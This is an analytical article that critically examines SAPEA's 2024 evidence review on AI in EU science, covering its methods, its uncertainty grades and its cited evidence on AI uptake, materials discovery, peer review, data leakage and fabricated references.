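# The 2024 SAPEA evidence review report on artificial intelligence in science

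## What is the SAPEA report, and how was it written?

SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) reviews the evidence on how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing scientific research. SAPEA stands for Science Advice for Policy by European Academies, a consortium of academy networks that reviews evidence for the European Commission. SAPEA published the report on 15 April 2024, alongside policy recommendations that the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors drew from it. Six researchers wrote the report, unpaid, over about half a year. They looked at who has the computing power and money for AI, how scientists use it, what goes wrong when they do, and how it affects researchers' jobs and training. The last chapter offers options for EU policy.

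The SAPEA report found no agreed definition of AI, so it uses the one that OECD countries settled on in November 2023. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes both ChatGPT and a program that finds planets in telescope data. The report gives particular weight to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. It covers research that uses AI, and includes research into AI itself only where that is relevant to such use.

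### The request

The report came out of the Scientific Advice Mechanism, the European Commission's system for getting advice from scientists. According to *Science Advice for Policy by European Academies*, a progress report in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, the mechanism has three parts. The Advisors, seven senior scientists, make policy recommendations. SAPEA reviews the evidence for them. A secretariat inside the Commission supports the work. SAPEA consists of five networks with some 120 academies in more than 40 countries, and the EU pays for it through its research programme, Horizon Europe. Euro-CASE, one of the five networks, led the work on AI.

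In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president and acting commissioner for research, asked the Advisors how the Commission could speed up the responsible use of AI in science. The aim was to make the EU more innovative and prosperous, strengthen its science, and help Europe get better at solving its social problems. *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (Verraes, 2023), a set of Commission slides, dates the formal request, or scoping paper, to 4 July.

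The question presupposes that faster uptake is good and leaves open only how to achieve it. The only restriction is the word "responsible", which the authors took to mean consistent with the basic commitments of science and with those of the EU, including the rule of law, fundamental rights and sustainable development.

The scoping paper split the question into four areas. The report covers three of them: the scientific process (area 2), researchers' education, careers and skills (area 3, "people"), and policy design (area 4). A separate workshop, held in Brussels on 26 and 27 October 2023, covered area 1, what AI might do for science in the future. Its 27 participants imagined research in 2035, for example that scientists would send AI avatars to conferences in their place. The workshop report is easy to confuse with the evidence review because SAPEA published both in 2024 under the title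 *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*, but it is subtitled "Foresight workshop report" and carries a disclaimer that it is not a review of evidence.

### The working group

SAPEA recruited the report's authors in the summer of 2023. Its *Call for nominations of experts* (2023) set a 14 August deadline for academies' nominations, and SAPEA received 172. A selection committee met on 28 August. It gave priority to scientific excellence and relevant expertise, and also considered gender, geography, career stage and availability.

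Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology, who works on the computer analysis of images, co-chaired the group. The other co-chair was at first Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, a specialist in responsible AI. Dignum sat on the selection committee but left in the first week of September. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, who works on AI and environmental modelling at the Dalle Molle institute in Switzerland, took over on 19 September. The other four members were:

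- Paul Groth, University of Amsterdam (data science)
- Patrícia Martinková, Czech Academy of Sciences (statistics)
- Arlindo Oliveira, Instituto Superior Técnico, Portugal (machine learning)
- Karen Yeung, Birmingham Law School (law and the regulation of technology)

Half of the group's six members were women, and two thirds were in mid-career. Five came from computing or statistics and one from law. None was a laboratory scientist or historian, so the group depended heavily on the literature and invited experts for evidence of how well AI works in those fields.

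### The literature searches

SAPEA calls the report a rapid review, which is a literature review that shortens the steps of a full systematic review to meet a deadline, in this case the first quarter of 2024. In a systematic review, the team sets its question and rules in advance and searches several databases broadly. Two people usually screen the records independently, and the team then rates the quality of every study it keeps, using a standard checklist, before combining the results. The whole process often takes a year or more. A rapid review saves time by searching more narrowly, having one person do the screening, or skipping the quality ratings. These shortcuts make the review more likely to miss important studies or reflect one person's preferences. Without quality ratings, readers also cannot easily tell weak studies from strong ones.

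Specialists at Cardiff University ran the searches. They did the main one on 2 August 2023, almost four weeks before the selection committee met, so most of the eventual authors can have had no say in its terms. It looked at titles only, and a title had to contain a word from each of four groups:

1. a term for AI, such as "machine learning"
2. a word such as "trend", "impact", "discovery" or "risk"
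3. a word for science or for one of its fields
4. a word such as "review", "survey" or "analysis"

Scopus, a large database of academic papers, returned 763 records. Web of Science, its main rival, returned 596, and the ACM Guide to Computing Literature returned 112. After the team removed duplicates, 887 records remained for screening. SAPEA does not say how many of these it kept.

Rules like these pick up overviews but miss original studies. "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold", the 2021 paper on DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is one of the report's leading examples of what AI can do, but its title contains no term from the first group. "Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science", a 2023 paper by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the report's main source on errors in machine-learning research. Its title contains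 no term from the second or fourth group. The Cardiff team filled some of these gaps with small extra searches. In one, they searched the titles of review articles for "alphafold", found 12 articles and kept 4.

The later searches took other shortcuts. For skills and education, the team limited its Web of Science search to 2022 and 2023 and got 635 records. The searcher also went through the first 20 of more than 100 pages of results on the subject from Overton, a database of policy documents. An Overton search on research funding returned 44,768 results, and the searcher took what looked relevant from the first three pages. For policy design, the team used only abstracts.

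None of this is unusual for a rapid review, and Cardiff published its search terms, dates and counts, so anyone can see what it did. But the searches supplied only part of the report's evidence. SAPEA also lists three workshops and the authors' own knowledge of the field as sources.

### The workshops and the peer review

The authors heard from people outside the group at the workshops. Eighteen invited experts discussed the scientific process online on 15 and 16 November 2023. Nine discussed people and careers online on 7 December, and another nine discussed policy design on 10 January 2024, some of them in Brussels. Each expert gave a talk, listed the publications behind it and took questions. The published summaries follow the Chatham House rule, so readers can find out who attended but not who made which point.

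Commission staff attended all three workshops, and Advisors attended two. This slightly blurs the division of labour between the Commission, which asked the question, and the experts who answered it, but there is no sign that the staff or Advisors steered the findings.

The authors finished a first draft in January, the month of the last workshop. In February it went to four reviewers for double-blind peer review, in which neither side knows the other's names. Three reviewers judged that the report answered the questions put to it, used up-to-date literature, was rigorous enough, supported its conclusions and showed no sign of bias. SAPEA does not record the fourth reviewer's view on these points. One reviewer objected that the draft did not acknowledge the gaps in the evidence on AI in arts and culture, and the working group replied that this was outside its scope.

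In response to other comments, the authors added material on language models, the humanities, and the difficulty researchers have in reproducing one another's results. Reproducibility became one of the report's main themes, so the review seems to have shaped the report's substance as well as its wording. The work took about five months from the first meeting of the full group to the final draft.

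### Conflicts of interest and overlapping roles

Every member of the working group had to fill in the Commission's standard declaration of interests, and SAPEA found no conflicts. The workshop experts declared any interests at the start of their talks and did not have to fill in the form. Four of them reported a potential conflict, which the other participants acknowledged before the discussion went on.

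SAPEA states in an annex that it did not systematically check who had sponsored the studies it used, or the studies' conflict-of-interest statements. This omission matters more in AI than it would in many fields, because companies lead much of the research, as the report stresses, and several of the report's success stories, including AlphaFold, come from papers that company researchers wrote about their own systems.

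A further limit is that at least 15 of the 37 workshop experts SAPEA thanks by name also wrote or co-wrote works the report cites. This overlap is visible only by comparing two lists at the back of the report. Cecilia Rikap, who studies the economic power of technology companies, and Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, each wrote or co-wrote five of the cited works. Mike Thelwall, who has tested whether AI can score the quality of research papers, wrote or co-wrote two. The pages on cooperation between humans and machines rely on work by Janet Rafner and Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University, who were also workshop experts.

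Some overlap between the workshops and the literature is to be expected, because SAPEA invited people for their knowledge of the subject and asked them to draw on their own research. But the two then look like separate bodies of evidence when in places they are the same. An expert who wrote the main study on a question is also badly placed to tell the authors how far to rely on that study.

For example, the SAPEA report concludes in chapter 4 that the big technology companies take in as much knowledge from universities as they can and share as little as possible. It lists this among the findings with the least uncertainty, but the sentence in the body of the chapter on which the finding is based cites only a working paper by Rikap.

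### The uncertainty grades

Chapters 2 to 5 each end with a list of key findings, and the report gives each of the 22 findings one of three grades. "Little uncertainty" means a large body of evidence and systematic analyses support the finding. "Some uncertainty" means there is some evidence. "High uncertainty" means there is little evidence and no systematic analysis.

| Chapter | Little | Some | High |
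|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Landscape of AI research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Opportunities and benefits | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Challenges and risks | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Impact on researchers | 0 | 4 | 2 |

By this count, the report gives its most certain grades to findings about the risks of AI and its least certain to findings about how AI affects researchers' working lives. But the grades are too inconsistent to rely on heavily. In chapter 3, the report says that opportunities may develop for AI in qualitative and theoretical research in the humanities and social sciences, and adds, "No systematic evidence of those opportunities is currently available." It reasonably grades this finding "high uncertainty". Chapter 4 repeats the finding in almost the same words, including the sentence about missing evidence, but puts it under "little uncertainty", a heading that indicates a large body of systematic evidence.

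It is probably an editing slip, since a finding about opportunities has no obvious place in a chapter on risks, but six authors and four reviewers let it through. Another finding in chapter 3, that comprehensive studies of AI's effect on science as a whole are missing, is also odd. The report states it with apparent confidence but grades it "high uncertainty". The grade there describes how little anyone knows about the subject, while elsewhere it describes how well the evidence supports the claim.

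A written procedure for assigning the grades would have required a choice between the two meanings. Reviewers in medicine often use one called GRADE, which lists the reasons for marking a body of evidence up or down. The report's annexes give the date of nearly every database search, but they contain no such procedure and do not name the people who assigned the grades.

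## How did the report find that AI was changing scientific work?

SAPEA concludes that researchers in nearly every field are using more AI, and that uptake differs widely between fields. It rates both findings as having "little uncertainty". The evidence is mostly counts of publications, which support the findings fairly well, and a long list of successful projects, which is weaker evidence because the authors chose the projects for their success.

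### How many papers involve AI

SAPEA cites counts of AI-related publications from *Artificial intelligence for science* (Hajkowicz, Naughtin and colleagues, 2022), a report by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. By SAPEA's summary, the share of publications related to AI rose over three decades from under 0.5% to 4% in the health sciences, life sciences, social sciences and humanities, and from under 1% to 10% in the physical sciences. In computer science, it had reached 30% by 2022.

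To get these figures, Hajkowicz and colleagues searched The Lens, a database of 249 million scholarly works, for 214 phrases that experts had drawn up for the OECD. They counted a publication as AI-related if its title, abstract or keywords contained one of the phrases. The search returned 3.35 million works published between 1960 and 20 September 2022. The 4% figure combines areas with somewhat different shares. In 2021, the share was 3.9% in the social sciences and humanities, 3.4% in the life sciences and 2.6% in the health sciences. Individual fields differed more, with 8.3% in neuroscience and 1.6% in dentistry in 2022.

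A count like this shows where researchers are writing about AI, but not how many of them use it, because an essay on the ethics of chatbots counts as much as a study that used a neural network to find tumours. It also misses researchers who use AI without naming it in the abstract, which the CSIRO team expected to become more common as AI became routine. And it doesn't measure whether AI improved the research.

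Another problem is that the data stop ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. SAPEA uses the counts to illustrate how scientists are taking up generative AI and machine learning, but the counts contain almost no information about the chatbots that prompted much of the interest in the subject.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas published a better count in May 2026, in *When AI Meets Science*. They tried to separate papers that use AI as a research method from papers that only mention it. They took 227 million works from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and ran a language model on each abstract twice, first to copy out the sentences describing the study's methods, then to list those methods and label each one as AI or not. When people checked a sample of 911 abstracts, the model had found 96% of the papers that used AI, and 83% of the papers it labelled as using AI did use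 it.

| Field | Mention AI, 2021 (Hajkowicz and colleagues) | Use AI as a method, 2024 (Castro-Torres and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Life sciences | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Health sciences | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 3.9% | 2.8% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the first gives a share of all publications and the second a share of those that report any method. Still, the newer figures support SAPEA's account of widespread but uneven growth. In the social sciences and humanities, Castro-Torres and colleagues found that more papers mentioned AI than used it, probably because many discuss AI as a subject.

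The true level of use is probably higher. The team also checked the full text of about 348,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE and found AI methods in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% when it checked only the abstracts. The team thinks 7.6% is too high for science in general, since PLOS ONE publishes mostly quantitative work. Neither study counts researchers who ask a chatbot to correct the English in a paper, a use SAPEA also describes.

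The number of AI-related papers has since continued to grow. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in research, cites a count of about 80,000 in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024.

### Examples chosen for success

Most of the report's third chapter lists projects that use AI. Neural networks find planets in noisy telescope data, control the plasma in fusion experiments, forecast the weather in minutes and help historians with ancient Greek inscriptions. SAPEA says the authors picked the most relevant and successful uses of AI and chose to "exclude controversial evidence that still needs to be better understood and investigated".

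Examples like these can show that AI is able to do something, but not how often AI projects work, because the failures are left out. The CSIRO report does cite a review that found none of 62 machine-learning models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest scans reliable enough for use in clinics, but SAPEA's third chapter includes no comparable failure. In the last chapter, SAPEA partly acknowledges the limits of this approach, saying that it relied on examples in the absence of peer-reviewed studies.

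The best of the report's examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape could take a doctoral student years. According to SAPEA, AlphaFold predicts thousands of shapes with more than 90% accuracy. Six months after the report came out, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker for work on predicting and designing protein structures.

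Two studies of new materials, which *Nature* published together in November 2023, have held up less well.

#### GNoME

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals could exist. A crystal is stable if it can't reach a lower energy by breaking down into other compounds. Decades of experiments had produced about 20,000 crystals that are stable according to calculations, and earlier computer searches had raised the total to 48,000. GNoME's neural network estimates the stability of candidate crystals, a slower physics calculation checks the promising ones, and the results go back into training the network.

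SAPEA reports that Google DeepMind's model "discovered" more than 2.2 million stable structures. "Predicted" would be more accurate, since these are results of calculations. The company described only about 380,000 of them as stable enough to be good candidates for synthesis. In support of the predictions, it noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

In the main published criticism of GNoME's predictions, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 that very few of the predicted compounds were new, credible and useful at once. This doesn't invalidate GNoME's method, but the number of predicted crystals is a poor measure of progress in materials science.

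#### The A-Lab

The second study, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), tested some computer predictions using the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. The study is not independent of the GNoME work, since Merchant and another GNoME author, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, also worked on it and the team checked its targets against Google DeepMind's data.

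The A-Lab works through each target compound in a loop:

1. A model trained on published chemistry proposes up to five recipes, based on how chemists made similar compounds. A second model picks the temperature.
2. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the result.
3. An X-ray machine measures how the powder scatters X-rays, and further models work out from the pattern which compounds are in it.
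4. If the target makes up half of the powder or less, an algorithm uses what it has learned about the reactions so far to suggest another recipe.

The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%. Chemists began to dispute this within weeks. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues argued in *PRX Energy* in March 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

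Part of their argument was about order in crystals. In many real compounds, two kinds of metal atom share the same positions more or less at random. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets can only represent crystals in which every atom has a fixed place. A compound that chemists already know in its disordered form can therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one. The two forms can also be hard to tell apart from their X-ray patterns, particularly when software analyzes them.

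*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reply in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel". The team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 successes out of 57, or 63%, after finding four results inconclusive and dropping one compound because it had been in the training data.

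Even after the correction, a laboratory that runs by itself for 17 days and makes most of its target materials could save chemists a lot of time. But 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes modelled on published ones, and the other six came from the algorithm that learns from failed attempts. The result is much stronger evidence that AI can automate routine chemistry than that it can discover materials.

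SAPEA cites the A-Lab as an example of AI "synthesising novel materials". The *PRX Energy* paper came out only a month before the report, perhaps too late for the authors to use, but the dispute had been public since December 2023. They should have left out the A-Lab or described the objections, according to their own rule about controversial evidence. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of robot laboratories, also credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

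### Has AI changed science as a whole?

SAPEA found no comprehensive study of how AI was changing scientific work. Of the work published since, the count by Castro-Torres and colleagues comes closest to such a study, because they also compared papers that use AI with papers that don't.

The report found that AI-based research concentrates on fewer topics and relies more on established statistical methods. It cites computer science more often than other research does, but does not cite other fields more. It also attracts more citations, which the report describes as unwarranted, and journals retract it more often. The report concludes that AI has so far changed how science produces knowledge less than its rapid spread would suggest.

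That seems a fair reading of the data, but topics and citations are indirect measures. A breakthrough like AlphaFold would register as a few more papers on an old topic. The data also end in 2024, before the most capable systems existed. The study is good evidence against the idea that more AI papers automatically mean science is being transformed. It can't show how many discoveries AI has brought about, or how many of them scientists would have made anyway.

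### Can AI judge research?

Scientists decide what to publish and fund largely through peer review, in which other experts in the field assess the work. SAPEA finds, with "little uncertainty", that AI tools can't yet do this reliably. Its main evidence is a British experiment.

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of experts score the research of every university, and the government's funding bodies use the results to share out money. In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) tested whether software could predict the scores.

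The team had access to almost all the provisional scores from the 2021 exercise. Its technical summary, *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022), gives a total of 148,977 journal articles in 34 subject areas. The models learned from articles experts had already scored, then predicted the scores of others from details such as citation rates, journal, keywords and title words.

In the best cases, the predictions matched the experts' scores 65% to 72% of the time. SAPEA says accuracy never exceeded 75%, which is correct but less precise. It reports the best results in the health and biological sciences and in economics. In the arts, humanities and social sciences, the models did about as well as random guessing.

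SAPEA's account of the funding is less careful. It says the scores decided £16 billion of funding, which makes sense only as a total over several years, since the funding bodies distribute roughly £2 billion a year on the basis of the REF. SAPEA also says that scientists who scored below three points out of four received nothing, but the money goes to universities, not individual scientists.

An accuracy of 72% would be a poor basis for judging one person's paper, but some of the errors cancel out across a whole university. The correlation between real and predicted average scores for institutions ranged from 0.66 to 0.91, depending on the subject, where 1 would be a perfect match. Small institutions would still have suffered, because in most subjects their overall scores could shift by up to 8%. But in the most predictable subjects, the software changed the results less than having experts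 score only half of each large institution's articles and doubling the result, which would also have saved work. The SAPEA report does not discuss any of these points.

A bigger limitation is that the models in the REF experiment never read the articles. They used statistics about a paper to guess what experts would think of it, and they relied on older methods than the language models that get so much attention in the rest of SAPEA's report. A language model can read the whole text, comment on the argument and look for mistakes, but the REF experiment doesn't show whether it does this well. One large experiment with a different kind of AI is weak support for a finding graded "little uncertainty".

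SAPEA also gives a reason to keep human reviewers even if a program could score every paper perfectly. Several scientists at its policy workshop argued that science is a communal practice, in which peers deliberate and answer one another, and that scientists can't legitimately hand this over to machines.

How convincing this is depends on what peer review is for. If its main purpose is to filter out bad papers, a more accurate filter is better, whether people or machines operate it. But something would be lost even with a perfect filter if a field also uses review to argue about its standards and hold its members to account. The workshop participants were surely right that review does more than sort papers. Yet SAPEA also reports that the growing number of papers is increasingly straining peer review, and reviewers who don't have time to read carefully don't deliberate much either.

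There is plenty of room for compromise between the two views in practice. SAPEA accepts that software can check for plagiarism, test whether statistics are valid and help find suitable reviewers. The publisher Frontiers already used an AI assistant to screen papers before sending them to people. The workshop's argument has some official backing in the case of grants, where the European Research Council has warned that using AI to assess applications goes against good scientific conduct.

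### Researchers' jobs and skills

SAPEA expects AI to support researchers more than replace them. AI tools could write code for statistical analysis, sort data, format manuscripts and screen papers for literature reviews, which would give researchers more time for work they can't delegate. SAPEA acknowledges that there is little evidence about researchers specifically, and it grades none of its findings on careers and skills as having "little uncertainty".

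The caution is justified because the claim that AI will mostly assist people in research and development rests partly on an analysis of 956 newspaper articles from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Another source is a review of research on automation, which rates science and academia as unlikely to be fully automated because they require specialised knowledge, analytic thinking, creativity and imagination.

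The report also warns that people who let a machine do part of their work may lose the ability to do it themselves. SAPEA is particularly concerned about critical thinking, writing and data analysis. This risk complicates the report's more hopeful prediction, because tests it cites found that AI-written code still needed checking by researchers who could program, and researchers who leave all their coding to AI get little practice at it.

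SAPEA also points out that many academics were struggling with their mental health before AI arrived. It cites a study in which 32% to 42% of academic employees were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder. It suggests that having to learn digital skills could add to the pressure, but grades this claim "high uncertainty".

### What has changed since early 2024

The report's treatment of AI agents has dated quickly. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and deciding what to do next. SAPEA discussed Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly prompted a language model to work towards a goal. SAPEA thought such systems might one day do complex tasks with little supervision, but considered the technology too limited for broad use. It described one working example from chemistry, Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan experiments and run them on laboratory robots.

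The report's example from mathematics was AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024. A language model suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, and a second program deduces what follows from them. SAPEA reports that the system solved geometry problems nearly as well as an average gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was impressive at the time, although Olympiad problems are exercises whose answers the organisers already know.

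By late 2026, AI agents could do a day's worth of skilled programming on their own, and AI had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These advances matter most for SAPEA's reassurance about jobs, which rested partly on the idea that machines would take over repetitive work while people kept the analytic and creative work. AI's recent results in mathematics make that division hard to defend, although they don't show that researchers are losing their jobs.

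## What did the report find about reproducibility, fabrication and bias?

SAPEA concludes that AI is worsening science's reproducibility problems, that it makes fake and poor papers easier to produce, and that AI systems pass on the biases in their training data. The evidence on reproducibility was fairly strong. There was little evidence on fabrication in 2024, but large audits have since shown that invented references are spreading quickly. Most of the evidence SAPEA cites on bias comes from outside science.

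### Data leakage

SAPEA defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to get the same or similar results as an earlier study using the same or similar methods. It acknowledges that nobody had systematically evaluated error in scientific papers. Its main evidence is a 2023 survey by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The survey collected reviews in which researchers had looked for mistakes in their own fields' machine-learning papers. Every review reported data leakage, an error in which researchers test a model with information it should not have had, so that it looks more accurate than it is.

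Suppose a model gets 70% of new cases right. Researchers test it on 100 cases, but 30 of these are copies of training cases that the model has memorised. It gets all 30 right, along with 70% of the other 70, so it scores 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. The researchers publish that score, but anyone who uses the model on new cases will get 70%.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage, in three groups:

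1. The test data get mixed up with the training data. Besides leaving in duplicates, researchers may have no separate test set at all, or may use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose variables.
2. The model uses a variable that gives away the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
3. The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

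Leakage can overturn a study's conclusion. Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed the four papers that made this comparison, all from leading journals, and found leakage in each that nobody could have detected just by reading the paper. Once they had corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

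Leakage doesn't fit SAPEA's definition of reproducibility well, though. Rerunning the civil war studies with the original code and data would produce the same inflated results, so the studies could still meet that definition. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter standard, which requires the code and data to be available and the analysis to be correct. SAPEA gives both definitions without discussing the difference. The difference matters in practice because publishing the code lets other people find an error but doesn't remove it.

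### How many papers are affected?

SAPEA says that Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found errors in more than 300 papers, but the published version gives 294. The higher number fits an earlier draft, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), in which they counted 329. They have since kept a running list on a Princeton University web page of the same name.

| Version | Reviews | Fields | Affected papers |
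|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2022 | 20 | 17 | 329 |
| Published paper, 2023 | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| Web page, May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

The discrepancy in SAPEA's figure is small, and the later count exceeds that figure. But the total depends heavily on which reviews exist and how strictly one reads them. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, while the web page counts 16. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers.

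These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only fields where someone looked for it. The rates ranged from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, and that seems right. The survey is strong evidence that leakage occurs in many fields, but it can't be used to estimate what share of AI-based research is wrong.

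### Opacity

SAPEA's other main explanation for unreliable results is opacity, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its output. Researchers often can't tell which features of the data led a neural network to its answer, so they may not notice when it relies on a coincidental pattern. Companies that keep their models secret make this worse. If a company doesn't disclose its training data, for example, scientists can't rule out that the model was trained on their test cases.

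Still, the best-documented errors had little to do with the models' inner workings. The civil war results were wrong because of how the researchers prepared their data, and leakage affected the simple models as well as the complex ones. Because they had the data and code, Kapoor and Narayanan could find the mistakes without explaining what went on inside any model.

SAPEA also cites a 2021 paper for which Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed over 50 AI practitioners, working in areas from wildlife conservation to public safety and health. Many had experienced "data cascades", in which a problem with the data spreads through an AI system and causes harm later. The interviews show how a small mistake early in a project can become serious, but they can't show how often this happens in research because they concern AI in practical use.

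### Do checklists help?

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which they must argue that their model doesn't suffer from leakage. In 2023, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues followed with a broader checklist, REFORMS, in *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*. They ask researchers to state which population their claim is about, why they used machine learning and what data they trained and tested the model on.

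The evidence that such forms work is weak. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that their info sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers, but they designed the sheet and already knew what was wrong with the papers. A researcher who doesn't realise that the data contain duplicates could fill in the form honestly but incorrectly. Other people can check the answers only if they have the code and data, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the sheets can't prevent false claims.

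Peer review at prestigious journals isn't a dependable safeguard either. A 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had over 600 citations before anyone found leakage in it, according to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog AI Snake Oil. In late 2025, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarker research, still described leakage as a recurring problem and recommended that the field adopt info sheets.

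### The report's evidence on fabrication

SAPEA finds, with "little uncertainty", that AI tools are adding to the strain on scientific publishing. It gives two reasons: the tools generate misinformation, and they could help people create paper mills or predatory journals. Paper mills are businesses that produce and sell fake scientific papers, and predatory journals charge authors to publish poor or even fake work. Most of the cited evidence concerns the possible help to paper mills and predatory journals, rather than the misinformation the tools already generate.

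SAPEA's example of an invented reference comes from a single abstract. Babl and Babl (2023), in *Generative artificial intelligence*, gave ChatGPT made-up results from a trial of a steroid in 177 children with heel pain and asked for a 250-word abstract with two references. The abstract was good enough that they doubted a conference would reject it, but one of the references didn't exist.

Larger tests were already available. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write about 42 topics. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, in their test, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented.

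SAPEA relies on a somewhat bigger experiment for its evidence on fabricated data. Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write 50 more from the titles alone, so that it had to make up the results. Four members of the research team then judged 25 abstracts each. They recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated ones. They knew some of the abstracts were fake, which a journal editor normally wouldn't. The experiment shows that a chatbot can invent plausible results, but it doesn't show that anyone was publishing them.

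SAPEA cites a 2023 news article by Layal Liverpool on paper mills. It also repeats a claim from *The Economist* that the number of predatory journals in English had grown from about 1,000 in 2010 to at least 13,000 "today". But the linked article dates from May 2020, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused that growth.

Two small experiments and some news reports fall short of the "large body of evidence and systematic analyses" that the grade requires, so "some uncertainty" would have been more accurate. SAPEA's concern did later prove justified.

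### Invented references since 2024

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the broadest audit so far. They looked up every title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for the ones they couldn't find. Some real works are missing from all three, but the share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022, so the team treated the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025, these made up 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal articles, 0.39% on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. The team estimates that the collections it studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

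A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, tried to confirm each case individually. The team verified 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as fabricated, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

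The two teams agree on the trend but report very different rates. Zhao and colleagues' figures for biomedical journals imply roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers in August 2025, while Topaz's team found about 0.5 per 100 at the end of that year. Topaz's number is almost certainly too low. According to Practical Neurology, his team excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, but it could be too high if references that are hard to match for reasons other than fabrication have also become more common since 2022.

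Even researchers who work on language models make this mistake. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

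Journals rarely catch invented references before publication or correct them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

### Fraud or carelessness?

An invented reference can come from a paper mill, or from an honest author who trusted a chatbot and didn't check its output. Topaz's team could not determine the causes, but the pattern suggests carelessness is more common. Of the 2,810 papers the team flagged, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that most of the growth came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references. If paper mills were generating whole manuscripts and leaving them unchecked, there should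 be many more papers full of invented references.

There are also signs of organised fraud. Topaz's team found 11 papers from 2025 in a single surgical journal that shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The papers covered subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. A paper with only one invented reference may still be fraudulent, since a competent fraudster would check most of the references.

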